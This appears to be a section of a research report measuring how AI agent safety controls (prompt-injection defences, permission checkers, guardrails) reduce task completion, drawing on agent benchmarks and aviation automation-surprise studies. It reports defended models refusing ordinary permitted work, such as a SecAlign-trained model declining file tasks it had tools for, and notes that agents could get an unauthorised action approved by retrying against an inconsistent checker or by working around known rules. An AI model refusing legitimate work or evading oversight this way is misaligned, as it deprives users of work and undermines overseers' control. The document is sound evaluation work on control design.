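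FIDES could in principle permit those other tasks, but according to Kolluri and colleagues, it sometimes reads a variable it doesn't need, and the policy then blocks its later actions. Prudentia, which must justify reading a variable, completed up to 25% more of the data-independent tasks without human help. The comparison in *Trident* also suggests that blocked actions are the main cause of the lost tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES completed 38.1% of AgentDojo tasks on its own and 84.5% when a human approved every request, close to the 86.6% completed with no defense. Human approval can therefore restore tasks lost to narrowed scope, but the agent must escalate to complete them.

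A control can leave an agent few tasks it can complete when nearly all of them depend on untrusted data. Trident's benchmark, ReplanInject, has 45 tasks, and in 43 of them untrusted content determines part of the plan. Without attacks, GPT-4.1 completed about 86% of tasks undefended, 60.7% under Trident, 7.4% under CaMeL and 4.4% under FIDES. Across CaMeL's 1,215 runs with that model, with and without attacks, its policy denied a call that contained nothing from the attacker in 574. These denials were recorded only because the researchers kept assigning tasks that CaMeL was unlikely to finish, whereas a real user would probably have stopped assigning them.

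*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks that all require the agent to change its plan along the way. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the paper's main comparison, while undefended GPT-4o completed 53.3%. The paper also tests Tool Filter, which has the model select the tools a task needs at the outset and removes the rest. With this filter, GPT-4o completed 8.3%, because the filter had often removed tools that became necessary later. For example, it might remove a shopping agent's email tool before the agent finds that the checkout page requires a code sent by email. The same filter does little harm on AgentDojo.

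Li and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's tasks as needing this kind of replanning, while Costa and colleagues call 20 data-dependent. The counts probably differ because a plan can include a condition in advance, such as "if there is a meeting request, create the event", whereas replanning means adding steps that nobody foresaw. Trident's results suggest that unforeseen steps are the harder of the two to handle. It completed only 22.0% to 41.4% of the attacked runs on the 18 ReplanInject tasks where the actions to take depend on the content. On the other 27 tasks, it completed 89.5% with Sonnet 4.5.

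### Reading autonomy from the code

Researchers can also read an agent's permissions from its code without running it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes, mostly by looking for particular settings. For example, the human_input_mode setting determines whether the agent consults a person always, only about when to stop, or never. The researchers measured how well their scores agreed using Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

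| Attribute | What the highest score means | Applications with that score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent can run arbitrary code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | It can reach the internet and the local machine | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Interactions between agents have no limit | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | Agents never consult the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
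| Observability | The system keeps no logs | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

Inspecting an agent's code and settings takes little effort and can't cause an accident. It also reveals the removal of tools that no one has tried to use, which wouldn't appear in logs. Comparing the settings from before and after a control was introduced would give an exact list of what the control removed.

The scores are too coarse for that purpose. An application with twelve specific tools and an application with two would both score "middle" for actions, so a control could remove ten tools without changing the score. Agreement was also lowest on actions, the attribute closest to scope. Cihon and colleagues attribute this partly to developers who add their own tools or use other frameworks alongside AutoGen.

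Settings can also give a false impression of how closely people supervise an agent. An agent set to consult a person at every step may continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. In other applications, one agent talks to the user while several more work unsupervised. The code also doesn't show a permission checker's decisions, which a language model makes while the agent runs, or which access rights an outside service will grant. It contains no information about what users want done.

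### Testing on work people wanted before the control

A researcher can estimate the missing tasks by drawing the test set from work that people wanted before the control existed. Current logs are unsuitable because users have already stopped asking for what the control forbids. In the deployment example, a sample of jobs from before the policy would show that 20% were lost, which a sample of current jobs would miss.

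The same agent then attempts each old job once with the control and once without it, in a copy of the systems involved. Suppose it completes 160 of 200 jobs without the control and 130 with it, an estimated loss of 15 percentage points. Because agents don't always repeat a success, a few jobs may succeed only with the control. If 4 do, and 34 succeed only without it, the 95% confidence interval for the loss is about 9 to 21 points.

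Old agent logs may omit long jobs, because users may never have delegated them if an earlier control required approval for every command. Support tickets, calendars and lists of finished projects are better sources, since they also include work that people did themselves. The agent will fail at many of those jobs with or without the control, so those failures don't count as losses.

The sample of tasks should match the organisation's own mix of work. FIDES lowered o1's score by 5.5 points on AgentDojo's office tasks and by 40 on its banking tasks, so an average over all four kinds of task would be a poor estimate for either an office or a bank.

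A sample of past work also goes out of date. As agents improve, people want to delegate jobs they would not have considered a year earlier, and a control can rule those out without affecting any job in the sample. A company could find some of these jobs by first introducing the control to randomly chosen teams, then comparing what teams with and without it delegate. Jobs that only the teams without the control delegate are probably ones that the other teams have stopped requesting.

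## Lost task completion in agent benchmarks

Blocks, stops, delays and missing tools can all leave a task unfinished. Benchmarks measure their combined effect as the drop in the share of tasks an agent completes when researchers add a control and nobody is attacking the agent. This drop is easy to compare between controls, but it doesn't show which kind of loss caused it. Many researchers never measure it. According to *The Price of Safety* (2026), most papers on defences for agents' memory report how often attacks succeed, but only a few also report a figure for the agent's usefulness.

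### How AgentDojo scores a task

Much of the evidence comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 40 office, 21 messaging, 20 travel and 16 banking tasks in simulated settings. In one task, the user asks how many appointments they have on a certain day. In another, the agent must look up a hotel's reviews and book a room only if the rating is above 4.

Each task has its own scoring program, which inspects the agent's answer, compares the simulated data before and after the run, and returns a pass or a fail. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injected instruction that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

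AgentDojo measures completion both with and without attacks, but only the figure without attacks isolates what a defence costs. When attacks are present, a defence can raise completion simply by preventing hijacks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recomputes the results for GPT-4o on 76 of the tasks from AgentDojo's published runs:

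| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 82.9% | +15.8 points |
| Keeping only the tools the model selects in advance | 69.7% | +2.6 points |
| A classifier that looks for injections in tool results | 42.1% | −25.0 points |

Repeating the request made the agent more useful, presumably because it kept the model's attention on the original instructions. The classifier made the agent less useful because it raised many false alarms, and each alarm ended the run.

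These runs date from 2024, but newer models can lose just as much. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that screens what the agent reads. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the filter cut completion on AgentDojo tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%, a loss of 39% of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete. This is close to the 37% that GPT-4o lost to the classifier. A more capable agent doesn't help much if the filter is making the mistakes.

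AgentDojo has too few tasks to reliably detect small losses in task completion. In Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version of the benchmark in a public library of AI tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completes 83.3% of tasks, plus or minus 3.8 points. That margin matches one standard error for about 96 tasks. If researchers treated runs with and without the safety control as independent samples, the completion rates would have to differ by more than 10 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The same model completes 88.7% of tasks in the original version, so researchers should also run both conditions in the same software.

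### What the agent does after a block

A blocked agent may find another route, retry without success or give up. One false block can therefore leave the task unaffected or make it fail, depending partly on the harness. AgentDojo's classifier aborts the run. In Claude Code's auto mode, the harness returns the denial to the agent as a tool result, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not try to get around the block. OpenAI's reviewer also returns reasons, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

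A simple formula shows how much recovery matters. Let f be the chance that a control wrongly blocks an action, r the chance that the agent recovers from a block, and n the number of actions the control checks. If blocks are independent, the share of otherwise successful tasks that the agent still completes is:

(1 − f × (1 − r))ⁿ

At a false-block rate of 0.4%, the figure Anthropic reported for auto mode, an agent doing tasks with 50 checked actions each would lose 18% of its tasks if every false block ended the task. It would lose 8% if it recovered from four blocks in seven, as in OpenAI's illustrative snapshot, and 1% if it recovered from 95% of blocks.

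The formula also suggests that benchmarks with short tasks understate the loss on longer tasks. The guard StepGuard checked an average of 4.22 tool calls per AgentDojo task. With that many checks, a false-block rate of 0.4% and no recovery from false blocks, an agent would lose less than 2% of tasks, compared with 18% of the 50-action tasks.

The absence of a human has the opposite effect. When auto mode reaches its limit on denials, it normally asks the user what to do, but without a user interface it terminates the process. Automated benchmarks usually run this way, so a stop that a user could resolve in ten seconds may count as a lost task. OpenAI's harness also ends a run after repeated denials.

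### Failure at the first step

*The Autonomy Tax*, a March 2026 study of training against prompt injection, reports some of the largest losses in task completion on record. Li and Zhao used tasks from AgentDojo, added an attack-like phrase to about 30% of the tool results and limited each agent to ten steps. StruQ trains a model to distinguish marked instructions from marked data, and SecAlign trains it to prefer safe responses over ones that obey an injected instruction.

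| Model and defence | Valid first action | Tasks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 96.9% | 86.6% | 5.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% | 5.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% | 5.5 |
| Mistral-7B, none | 97.9% | 50.5% | 6.1 |
| Mistral-7B, StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% | 8.7 |
| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% | 9.9 |

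Training with StruQ mostly caused malformed tool calls at the first step, while training with SecAlign caused models to refuse to act on 46% to 47% of tasks. For example, when a user asked for the quarterly report in the documents folder, the SecAlign version of Llama-3 replied that it could not interact with file systems, although the prompt listed tools for doing so.

The harness treated such failures as recoverable and asked the model to try another approach. Llama-3 with StruQ failed the first step on 77% of tasks but left only 20% unfinished, so it must have recovered from at least three quarters of its early failures. Mistral with SecAlign began more than half of its tasks correctly but finished only one of the 97. In one run it checked a bank balance as asked, then answered nine times in a row that it could not proceed with financial transactions. A model's first-step failure rate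 is therefore a poor predictor of how many tasks it will lose.

Single-prompt tests had not revealed this problem. Li and Zhao write that, on those tests, such defences typically reject over 90% of attacks and raise false alarms on under 5% of harmless prompts. Models often fail at the very first step, before small error rates can add up, so accumulated errors can't explain those failures. A likelier explanation is that a single-prompt test asks for a text answer, so a model can pass it after losing the ability to write a valid tool call.

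Li and Zhao blame shortcuts learned in training, such as treating certain words as signs of an attack. They collected 61 harmless technical passages containing words like "ignore" and "override", such as advice on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. Llama-3 refused none of them without a defence, 15 with SecAlign and 43 with StruQ. These numbers support the explanation but don't show how often the problem arises in practice, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult passages.

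The completion rates need more caution than the first-step failures. In every row, completed tasks and timeouts add up to 100%, which would mean that no run ended with a wrong answer. That would be surprising for models this small, since GPT-4o passes only about 69% of the same tasks under AgentDojo's own scoring. Llama-3 with StruQ also finished 41% of tasks within two steps, although it produced a valid first action on only 23%. In many of those runs, it had to do the whole task in the one step left after the failure. Li and Zhao define a completed task as one the agent finishes with a correct result, but their figures seem to count runs in which the agent declared itself finished. If so, the completion rates do not reliably measure useful work, though the timeouts still show that some agents got stuck.

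### A defence that cost one task

Li and Zhao describe a "fundamental capability-alignment paradox", in which training for safety destroys an agent's competence. Meta's version of SecAlign is a counterexample in their own data. It lost 1.0 point, or one task out of 97, measured against a slightly different base model. In a second run, where the harness marked tool results as untrusted in the way Meta intends, it completed 89.7% of tasks, more than the undefended baseline. Meta used preference optimisation, the same general training method as the other SecAlign models, so the damage seems to depend on the details of the training rather than being unavoidable.

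Li and Zhao tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is still unclear whether larger models suffer similar damage. They expect the mechanism to carry over to other sizes, perhaps with stronger or weaker effects. *RAISED* (2026) tested a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, on 500 harmless questions. Two standard ways of training against injections measurably changed the model's outputs. A third, self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, kept them close to the original. These results suggest that defence training still has side effects in newer models and that developers can avoid much of the effect, but they don't establish that such changes cause agents to fail tasks.

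*RAISED* identifies a second drawback of such training. A model that has learned to distrust tool results may leave a task unfinished when the next step depends on guidance in one. Such tasks resemble the data-dependent tasks that information-flow defences hinder, although here no policy blocks the action.

The useful lesson of *The Autonomy Tax* for current agents is that researchers should test a defended model on whole tasks with tools, because a model with a low false-alarm rate on single prompts can still be unable to start work as an agent.

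### When every block loses the task

Household robots provide a cleaner test of the link between false blocks and lost tasks. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 300 safe household instructions to an agent in a simulated home, with one guard attached at a time. Their false-block rate is the share of safe instructions that a guard intercepts, so it counts tasks rather than individual actions. The table shows results with GPT-4o as the planner. The last column gives the completion rate expected if every block lost the task and blocks were equally likely on tasks the agent would have passed and tasks it would have failed. It is calculated by reducing the unguarded completion rate by the share of instructions blocked.

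| Guard | Safe instructions blocked | Tasks completed | Expected if every block loses the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 64.8% | |
| AgentSpec | 3.4% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Llama Guard, text and image | 11.7% | 57.9% | 57.2% |
| EMBGuard, text and image | 19.4% | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama Guard, text only | 21.7% | 53.0% | 50.7% |
| EMBGuard, text only | 31.1% | 45.8% | 44.6% |
| RoboSafe | 91.0% | 11.3% | 5.8% |

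(The Llama Guard and EMBGuard rows are for versions that check the agent's plan before it acts.)

The expected and actual figures differ by less than 2.5 points for every guard except RoboSafe. Most of these guards end the episode when they intervene, so the agent has no chance to recover. RoboSafe can propose a corrective action instead, which may be why its agent completed about twice as many tasks as expected. RoboSafe still blocked so many safe instructions that the agent was almost useless.

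The table also shows why a false-block rate usually overstates the number of tasks lost. The unguarded agent failed 35% of the tasks, so a guard that blocked 100 instructions at random would prevent only about 65 successes. As agents improve, the same guard will prevent more successes.

Wang and colleagues also measured speed, as the average time per task with a guard divided by the average time without one. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, one version of Llama Guard had a ratio of 0.91, meaning the average time was 9% lower with the guard. But this guard blocked 18.4% of safe instructions, and blocked tasks lower the average because they end early. If the blocked tasks took 30% of the usual time, the remaining tasks must have taken about 5% longer than without the guard. A fair comparison of speed would include only tasks the agent completes both with and without the guard.

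### The same average can hide different losses

An average can hide lost work when a control helps on some tasks and hinders on others. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) used records of past failures to write 15 rules for coding agents. One prohibits weakening a failing test unless the user asks to change the test. The rules are in the agent's prompt, so they influence what the agent requests but can't block anything.

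Dai and Wang ran Claude Code with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 tasks, three times with the rules and three times without. Every task combined legitimate work with one step designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The test therefore had no attack-free tasks, but the researchers scored the legitimate work separately.

The agent completed all the legitimate work that remained feasible in 147 of 300 runs (49.0%) without the rules and 126 of 300 (42.0%) with them. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 3, so judging by the average alone, the rules may not have reduced completion.

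Three reviewers then compared the runs with the baseline and judged what the rules had changed in each:

| Effect of the rules | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safer, with no legitimate work lost | 100 |
| Safer, but some legitimate work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Legitimate work lost, with no change in safety | 25 |
| Less safe, with no legitimate work lost | 6 |
| Less safe, and some legitimate work lost | 1 |

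The rules made 129 runs safer, and in 100 of those the agent lost no legitimate work. Across all runs, the agent completed less legitimate work in 55 because of the rules, but the number of runs with all such work completed fell by 21. The other losses were in runs that would have been incomplete anyway, or were offset by runs in which the agent did better with the rules. In 25 runs, the agent lost work with no gain in safety, so these are the clearest cases for improving the rules.

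Suppose two controls each lower completion by 5 points on 100 tasks. Under control A, the agent loses 5 tasks and gains none, while under control B it loses 25 and gains 20. The 95% confidence interval for the net loss is about 1 to 9 points for A and −8 to 18 for B. A significance test based on these intervals would detect the loss from A but not from B, even though the agent loses five times as many tasks under B.

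Some of B's gains and losses could be chance. Researchers can estimate how many by running the agent twice without a safety control and counting the tasks whose results change. If about 20 tasks changed in each direction between those runs, B's effect would be mostly noise.

The AgentGuard comparison has a related weakness. No run with the rules can be paired with an otherwise identical run without them, so the reviewers had to judge whether the rules caused each difference, and they could see which runs had the rules. They agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.81), but they could have shared a bias.

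### One setting changed in six coding agents

Researchers can also find the cause of a loss by splitting a task into separate checks. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, all running on GLM-5.2. They changed one security setting at a time and ran each task ten times per setting. They measured usefulness as the share of checks passed, not tasks completed.

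| Control | Checks passed without it | Checks passed with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | 69.8% | 35.8% | −34.0 points |
| No network access | 90.9% | 66.4% | −24.5 points |
| Distrust of the project's own settings | 100% | 80.0% | −20.0 points |
| Approval by a separate model | 95.4% | 77.1% | −18.3 points |
| List of permitted commands | 99.2% | 97.7% | −1.5 points |
| List of forbidden commands | 94.6% | 99.8% | +5.2 points |

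Narrowed scope caused almost all of the two largest losses. Without network access, the agents passed 162 fewer checks, of which 161 required the network. They passed 436 of the 480 checks of local code, down from 437. In read-only mode, 347 of the 367 lost checks required the agent to make lasting changes. The 34-point loss therefore depends heavily on how many checks involve writing, and a benchmark of code-reading tasks might show almost no loss from the same setting.

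Distrusting the project caused an average loss of 20 points across five products, all of it from Google's Gemini CLI, which did not start in any of its 40 runs. The other four products tested both ways still passed every check.

The effect of requiring approval also differed greatly among the six products. The share of checks passed fell by 44.6 points for Qwen Code and 0.8 for Codex, and rose by 0.8 for Claude Code. All six used the same agent model, and the same separate model answered their permission requests, so most of this difference probably comes from which actions each harness sends for approval and how it handles a refusal.

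The gain from forbidding commands does not show that this control would help in ordinary work, because every task in the benchmark contained malicious material and some of the attacks spoiled the agent's legitimate output. Of the 29 additional checks passed, 15 came from reports that no longer contained a secret signing key. Without an attack, there would have been no key to keep out of the reports, so a test on harmless projects would probably show a smaller gain, or a loss.

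Scoring an agent by the share of checks it passes, rather than by whether it completes the task, can make a serious loss look mild. In one task, Claude Code had to repair a project's dependencies and install them from a package registry. Without network access it could not install the packages, yet it still passed 76% of the checks, down from 96%. AgentDojo's pass-or-fail scoring would count such a task as a complete failure. That is more accurate if the user needs the installed packages, but too harsh if the repair is useful on its own.

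### What a completed task can hide

Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't measure how much help the agent needed unless researchers limit the number of interventions, as in TCR@k. In the approval test by Zhu and colleagues, a model answered the agent's requests, so the 77.1% of checks passed doesn't account for the time and interruptions that the same setting would have caused a person in an office.

The score also doesn't include time, as long as the agent finishes within the limit. RoboGuard, another guard for household robots, makes the agent plan again when it finds a violation. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it blocked only 3.3% of safe instructions, so it probably stopped few tasks from being completed, but the average task took 15 times as long. The rules in *AGENTGUARD* added only 3.9% to the average time.

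Quality is harder to measure than completion. A program can verify that a calendar event exists or that a payment reached the right account, but it can't easily tell a careful summary from a barely adequate one. An agent that avoids a blocked tool may therefore write a barely adequate summary and still pass. Researchers could detect this by having people compare the results of paired runs without telling them which came from the agent under the control.

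## Unexpected behaviour: what automation-surprise research counts

False-block rates and completion rates don't measure whether the user expected a block. A user who doesn't know that a control will stop the agent can't prepare for it, and may come back from a break to find the work halted. Aviation researchers have studied a similar problem for decades, because autopilots also do things that pilots don't expect.

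### How an autopilot surprises its crew

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) take the concept from earlier work by Sarter, Woods and Billings and explain how such surprises develop in airliners.

An autopilot has many modes, and the same input can have different effects in each. A pilot who loses track of the current mode may make a mode error, which means entering an instruction that would have been right in another mode. The autopilot can also change mode without a direct command, because of its internal logic or a sensor reading. Either way, the crew is then wrong about what the system will do. Crews usually discover this from the aircraft's odd behaviour rather than from the displays.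 For example, the aircraft may fly through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover.

*Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* (Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe) describes a surprise that occurs during a climb. As the aircraft nears the altitude its pilot has set, the autopilot switches to a mode meant to level it off there. Air traffic control then assigns a lower altitude, and the pilot enters it. The entry has no effect in the new mode, and the aircraft keeps climbing without levelling off.

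According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users misunderstand how it works in some situations, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A permission checker for an AI agent can easily meet all three conditions, because it acts without being asked, few users know its rules, and a message such as "blocked by policy" gives users very little information.

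### Three surprises a year

Surprises are common in ordinary flying but seldom serious, as de Boer and Hurts (2017) found in *Automation surprise*, a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. Each pilot had about three a year on average. Under 10% of the reviewed cases led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong altitude. De Boer and Hurts estimate that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years. The longer interval roughly matches the other two figures, since 10% of three surprises a year is one every 3.3 years. (Rates per pilot and year also depend on how much each pilot flies.)

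Researchers disagree about why surprises happen. Parasuraman and Manzey place the fault in the individual pilot, who trusts the automation too much, stops paying close attention and loses awareness of the situation. Rankin, Woltjer and Field treat a surprise as a breakdown in sensemaking, the continuous process of fitting what one sees to what one expects. In their account, the pilot has an incomplete understanding of a complicated system and revises it once the mismatch becomes too large to ignore.

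*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) uses the survey to compare the two accounts. Of the 200 pilots, 180 described a recent surprise.

| | Prediction if pilots trust too much | Prediction if pilots lack understanding | What pilots reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after the surprise | Falls considerably | Need not fall | Unchanged in 59% of cases, much lower in 9% |
| Who notices | An alarm or a colleague | The pilot | The pilot in 89% of cases |
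| Cause | Too much trust, poor awareness | Poor knowledge of the automation | "System malfunction" in 63% of cases, too much trust in 21% |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that all three results favour the sensemaking account. The result on trust is the most convincing, although it relies on pilots' memory of how they felt. The result on who notices is weaker because the survey question was about the last time the pilot had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", which favours events that pilots noticed themselves.

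The evidence on causes depends heavily on interpretation. Most pilots blamed a malfunction, not their own lack of knowledge. De Boer and Dekker count these answers as misunderstandings because aircraft systems rarely malfunction, which is reasonable but is not what the pilots said. They also report that too much trust accounted for only 12% of answers, but this is 38 of the 315 causes that pilots named, whereas the 63% is a share of the 180 events. As a share of events, too much trust comes to 21%. If their 19% for lack of knowledge is also a share of events, pilots named too much trust slightly more often.

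The two accounts call for different remedies. Operators need better training or more discipline if inattention causes most surprises, but designers should change the system if it is hard to understand. For AI agents, the second case would also make surprise a drawback of the safety control itself, because even careful users would still be surprised.

### Testing what people understand

Surveys of past surprises depend on memory. Mauro and colleagues instead gave airline pilots written descriptions of surprising events, including the aircraft that kept climbing, and asked for explanations. In the 178 questionnaires they analysed, the share of pilots who gave only correct explanations ranged from 83% for the simplest event to 21% for one that involved the flight computer's descent calculations. Flying experience made no measurable difference to how well pilots explained the events. The pilots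 in the Dutch survey, however, had fewer surprises as they gained experience, so they may have learned what the automation does without learning why.

In *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles*, Eom and Lee (2015) tested people while they were using a system. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. They propose that in such systems the same input in the same displayed mode should always lead to the same next mode. A design with a single "standby" mode breaks this rule. The resume button restarts the cruise control if the driver has just braked, but does nothing if the driver has only just switched the system on, although the display is identical in both cases. A driver who believes the system is active may then wait for the car to slow down by itself.

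The experiment compared three interfaces, with five, four and three modes. Forty people drove a simulator with each interface, and each drive included ten events, such as another car cutting in. After each event, the experimenter covered the display and asked which mode the system was in, then uncovered it and asked again.

| Interface | Drivers who reported confusion | Wrong answers, display covered | Wrong answers, display visible |
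|---|---|---|---|
| Five modes | 31 of 40 | 66 of 400 | 40 of 400 |
| Four modes | 19 of 40 | 66 of 400 | 33 of 400 |
| Three modes | 2 of 40 | 18 of 400 | 4 of 400 |

Many more drivers reported confusion with five modes than with four, but the overall error rates (13% and 12%) did not differ by a statistically significant amount. More reported confusion therefore does not always mean more errors, which is a reason for caution about any survey of surprises.

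The five-mode interface was no easier to use than the four-mode one, even though only the five-mode one followed the consistency rule completely. Consistent behaviour helps only if people can learn it. The three-mode interface was both consistent and simple, but it automated less. Pressing the accelerator cancelled the cruise control until the driver pressed resume, whereas the five-mode cruise control took over again by itself after a brief press. All 40 drivers still preferred the three-mode interface.

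### Two controls with the same false-block rate

A count of surprises does not measure how much freedom a machine has lost. An agent might surprise its user constantly without any safety controls, and a control that blocked every action would soon surprise nobody. Cockpit and driving studies are still relevant to assessing a control's burden, because people can plan around behaviour they can predict.

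In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used a game to test the value of predictable AI errors. Players decided whether to accept an AI system's advice on objects passing along an assembly line. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16, and rejecting advice earned nothing. When the system was wrong about only one type of object, such as small circles, players gradually learned when to reject its advice. In another version, the system was wrong 85% of the time on that type and 15% on everything else. In that version, the share of players who chose correctly stayed near 50%.

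Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate systems can produce different results when people work with them. Each version of their game had only 25 paid online workers, and the researchers excluded the worst-performing quarter. The game also involved advice rather than permission, so applying the result to safety controls is an inference.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A developer gives an agent 20 similar tasks, each with 50 legitimate actions. Two controls each block one of those actions per task, so both have a false-block rate of 2%. Control A always blocks the download of a data file from an outside server. Control B blocks an action at random. Whenever the agent stops, the developer takes 20 minutes to notice and respond.

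With control A, the developer loses 20 minutes on the first task and learns the rule. Before each later task, they spend one minute fetching the file themselves:

20 + (19 × 1) = 39 minutes

With control B, there is nothing to learn:

20 × 20 = 400 minutes

The two controls have the same false-block rate and would stop an unprepared agent equally often, but B takes away ten times as much autonomy. If its prompt stated the rule, the agent could do the planning instead of the developer, for example by asking for the file before it starts work.

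A benchmark that runs each task once, with an agent that has no knowledge of the control, would measure no difference between A and B. Researchers would have to repeat similar tasks and measure whether the loss shrinks. They would also have to count the developer's extra minute, which control A's log would not record.

Researchers could also measure predictability directly by asking users, before each action, whether they expect the control to allow it. Eom and Lee asked drivers similar questions. The overall share of correct guesses would be useless, because a user who always guessed "allowed" would be right 98% of the time with either control. The share of blocks that users predicted would be much more informative. In the example, it could reach 19 of 20 for control A, but would be close to zero for B unless users guessed "blocked" very often.

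Predictability is only a partial remedy. If a policy forbids an agent to deploy its work, a developer who knows this in advance can set aside time to deploy it, but the agent still can't. An agent that knows exactly what a control checks might also find a way to take a forbidden action without being checked.

### Flapping

Control B is an extreme case, but real permission checkers can be partly random, because a language model doesn't always give the same answer to the same input. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tests its checker for this by running the same case repeatedly through its production system. Gomes and McPeak call the problem flapping in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. If the checker allows a case six times and blocks it four times, they usually conclude that the policy or the prompt is underspecified and tighten it.

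An average block rate can't reveal flapping. Suppose a checker judges ten legitimate actions ten times each and blocks 40 of the 100 attempts. It may have blocked the same four actions every time, which users could learn to expect, or it may have blocked every action four times. The chance that two runs of the same case disagree distinguishes these possibilities. If q is the probability of a block, that chance is:

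2 × q × (1 − q)

This is zero for an action that the checker always or never blocks, and 48% when q is 0.4. Ten runs are enough to find severe flapping but not mild flapping. A checker that blocks an action 10% of the time has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of allowing it ten times in a row.

Flapping can also make a control less safe. If the checker blocks an action 40% of the time and each decision is independent, an agent allowed to retry the action unchanged has a 94% chance of getting it through within three attempts (1 − 0.4³). Retrying makes a false block less of a hindrance, but it also lets an agent get an unauthorised action approved by persisting.

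Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's checker blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. They don't report how often the checker changes its decision on the same action, but results from another checker suggest that this does happen. Yang and colleagues ran the same 24 unauthorised actions through Claude Code's checker three times, and it missed between 10 and 16 each time. At least six decisions must therefore have changed between the run with the fewest misses and the run with the most.

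Averages can hide a lot of this instability. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, under 20 combinations of settings that control its randomness. The model refused 83% of the time overall, but its decision changed at least once for 32% of the requests. The experiment tested refusals by an older model, so these figures can't be applied directly to current permission checkers.

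Clearer policies would probably remove much of the flapping, but not all of it. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested models that judge whether an agent behaved safely by rewording the policy they applied. Depending on the model, 53% to 72% of the changed verdicts could be explained by an ambiguous case or by new wording that was not quite equivalent. Another 18% to 43% occurred on clear cases with equivalent wording. One verdict changed from unsafe to safe when an exception unrelated to the case moved to the front of the policy.

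### Surprise in coding agents

Researchers have begun to apply the idea of automation surprise to AI agents. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using the agent OpenClaw, compares cockpit surprises with the students' reactions when the agent wrote files or sent emails without warning. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) draw on automation-surprise research to classify 695 incidents involving AI systems. They caution that this research dealt with trained operators of machines with fixed functions, whereas agents take open-ended requests from ordinary users. Neither paper treats unpredictability as a cost to be measured alongside a control's false-block rate. That use of the idea is this report's inference, as is the example of controls A and B.

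*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026), the closest published study, examines 30 episodes that users of Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI reported on GitHub. In each, the agent or one of its controls did something the user didn't expect. Only 3 episodes involved an enforced control that the user had understood correctly and that failed anyway. In 17, the control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. One Claude Code user had written safety rules for certain project folders, but the rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool, so they had no effect when it edited files through shell commands. The pattern across these episodes fits the sensemaking account better than the inattention account.

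No user in the 30 episodes noticed the problem before the action began, and 16 noticed only after damage had occurred. The first result is unsurprising because Yan included only episodes with real consequences, which a user who noticed in time could often have prevented. Yan also favoured well-documented cases and coded them alone, so the counts don't show how common such breakdowns are.

Most of the episodes concern agents that did too much, but in three, a control blocked an action that the user had clearly authorised and offered no way to proceed. Some Codex users had given the agent full access and told it never to ask for approval. It still could not delete cache folders that they had checked and asked it to delete, and the only explanation was "blocked by policy". Because approval requests were off, the users couldn't approve the deletions.

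The Codex blocks also varied between conversations, which looks like flapping from the outside. The cause was apparently a saved setting that overrode the one on the screen, so the control followed a rule that users couldn't see. Repeating the same action in one conversation, as in Cursor's test, might therefore have produced the same answer every time. Pilots face a similar problem when air traffic control changes their runway. Mauro and colleagues explain that whether the aircraft follows the new route can depend on when the pilot enters the change, so the flight computer seems to work only some of the time. Testers would have to vary the hidden conditions as well as repeat the case to find this kind of unpredictability.

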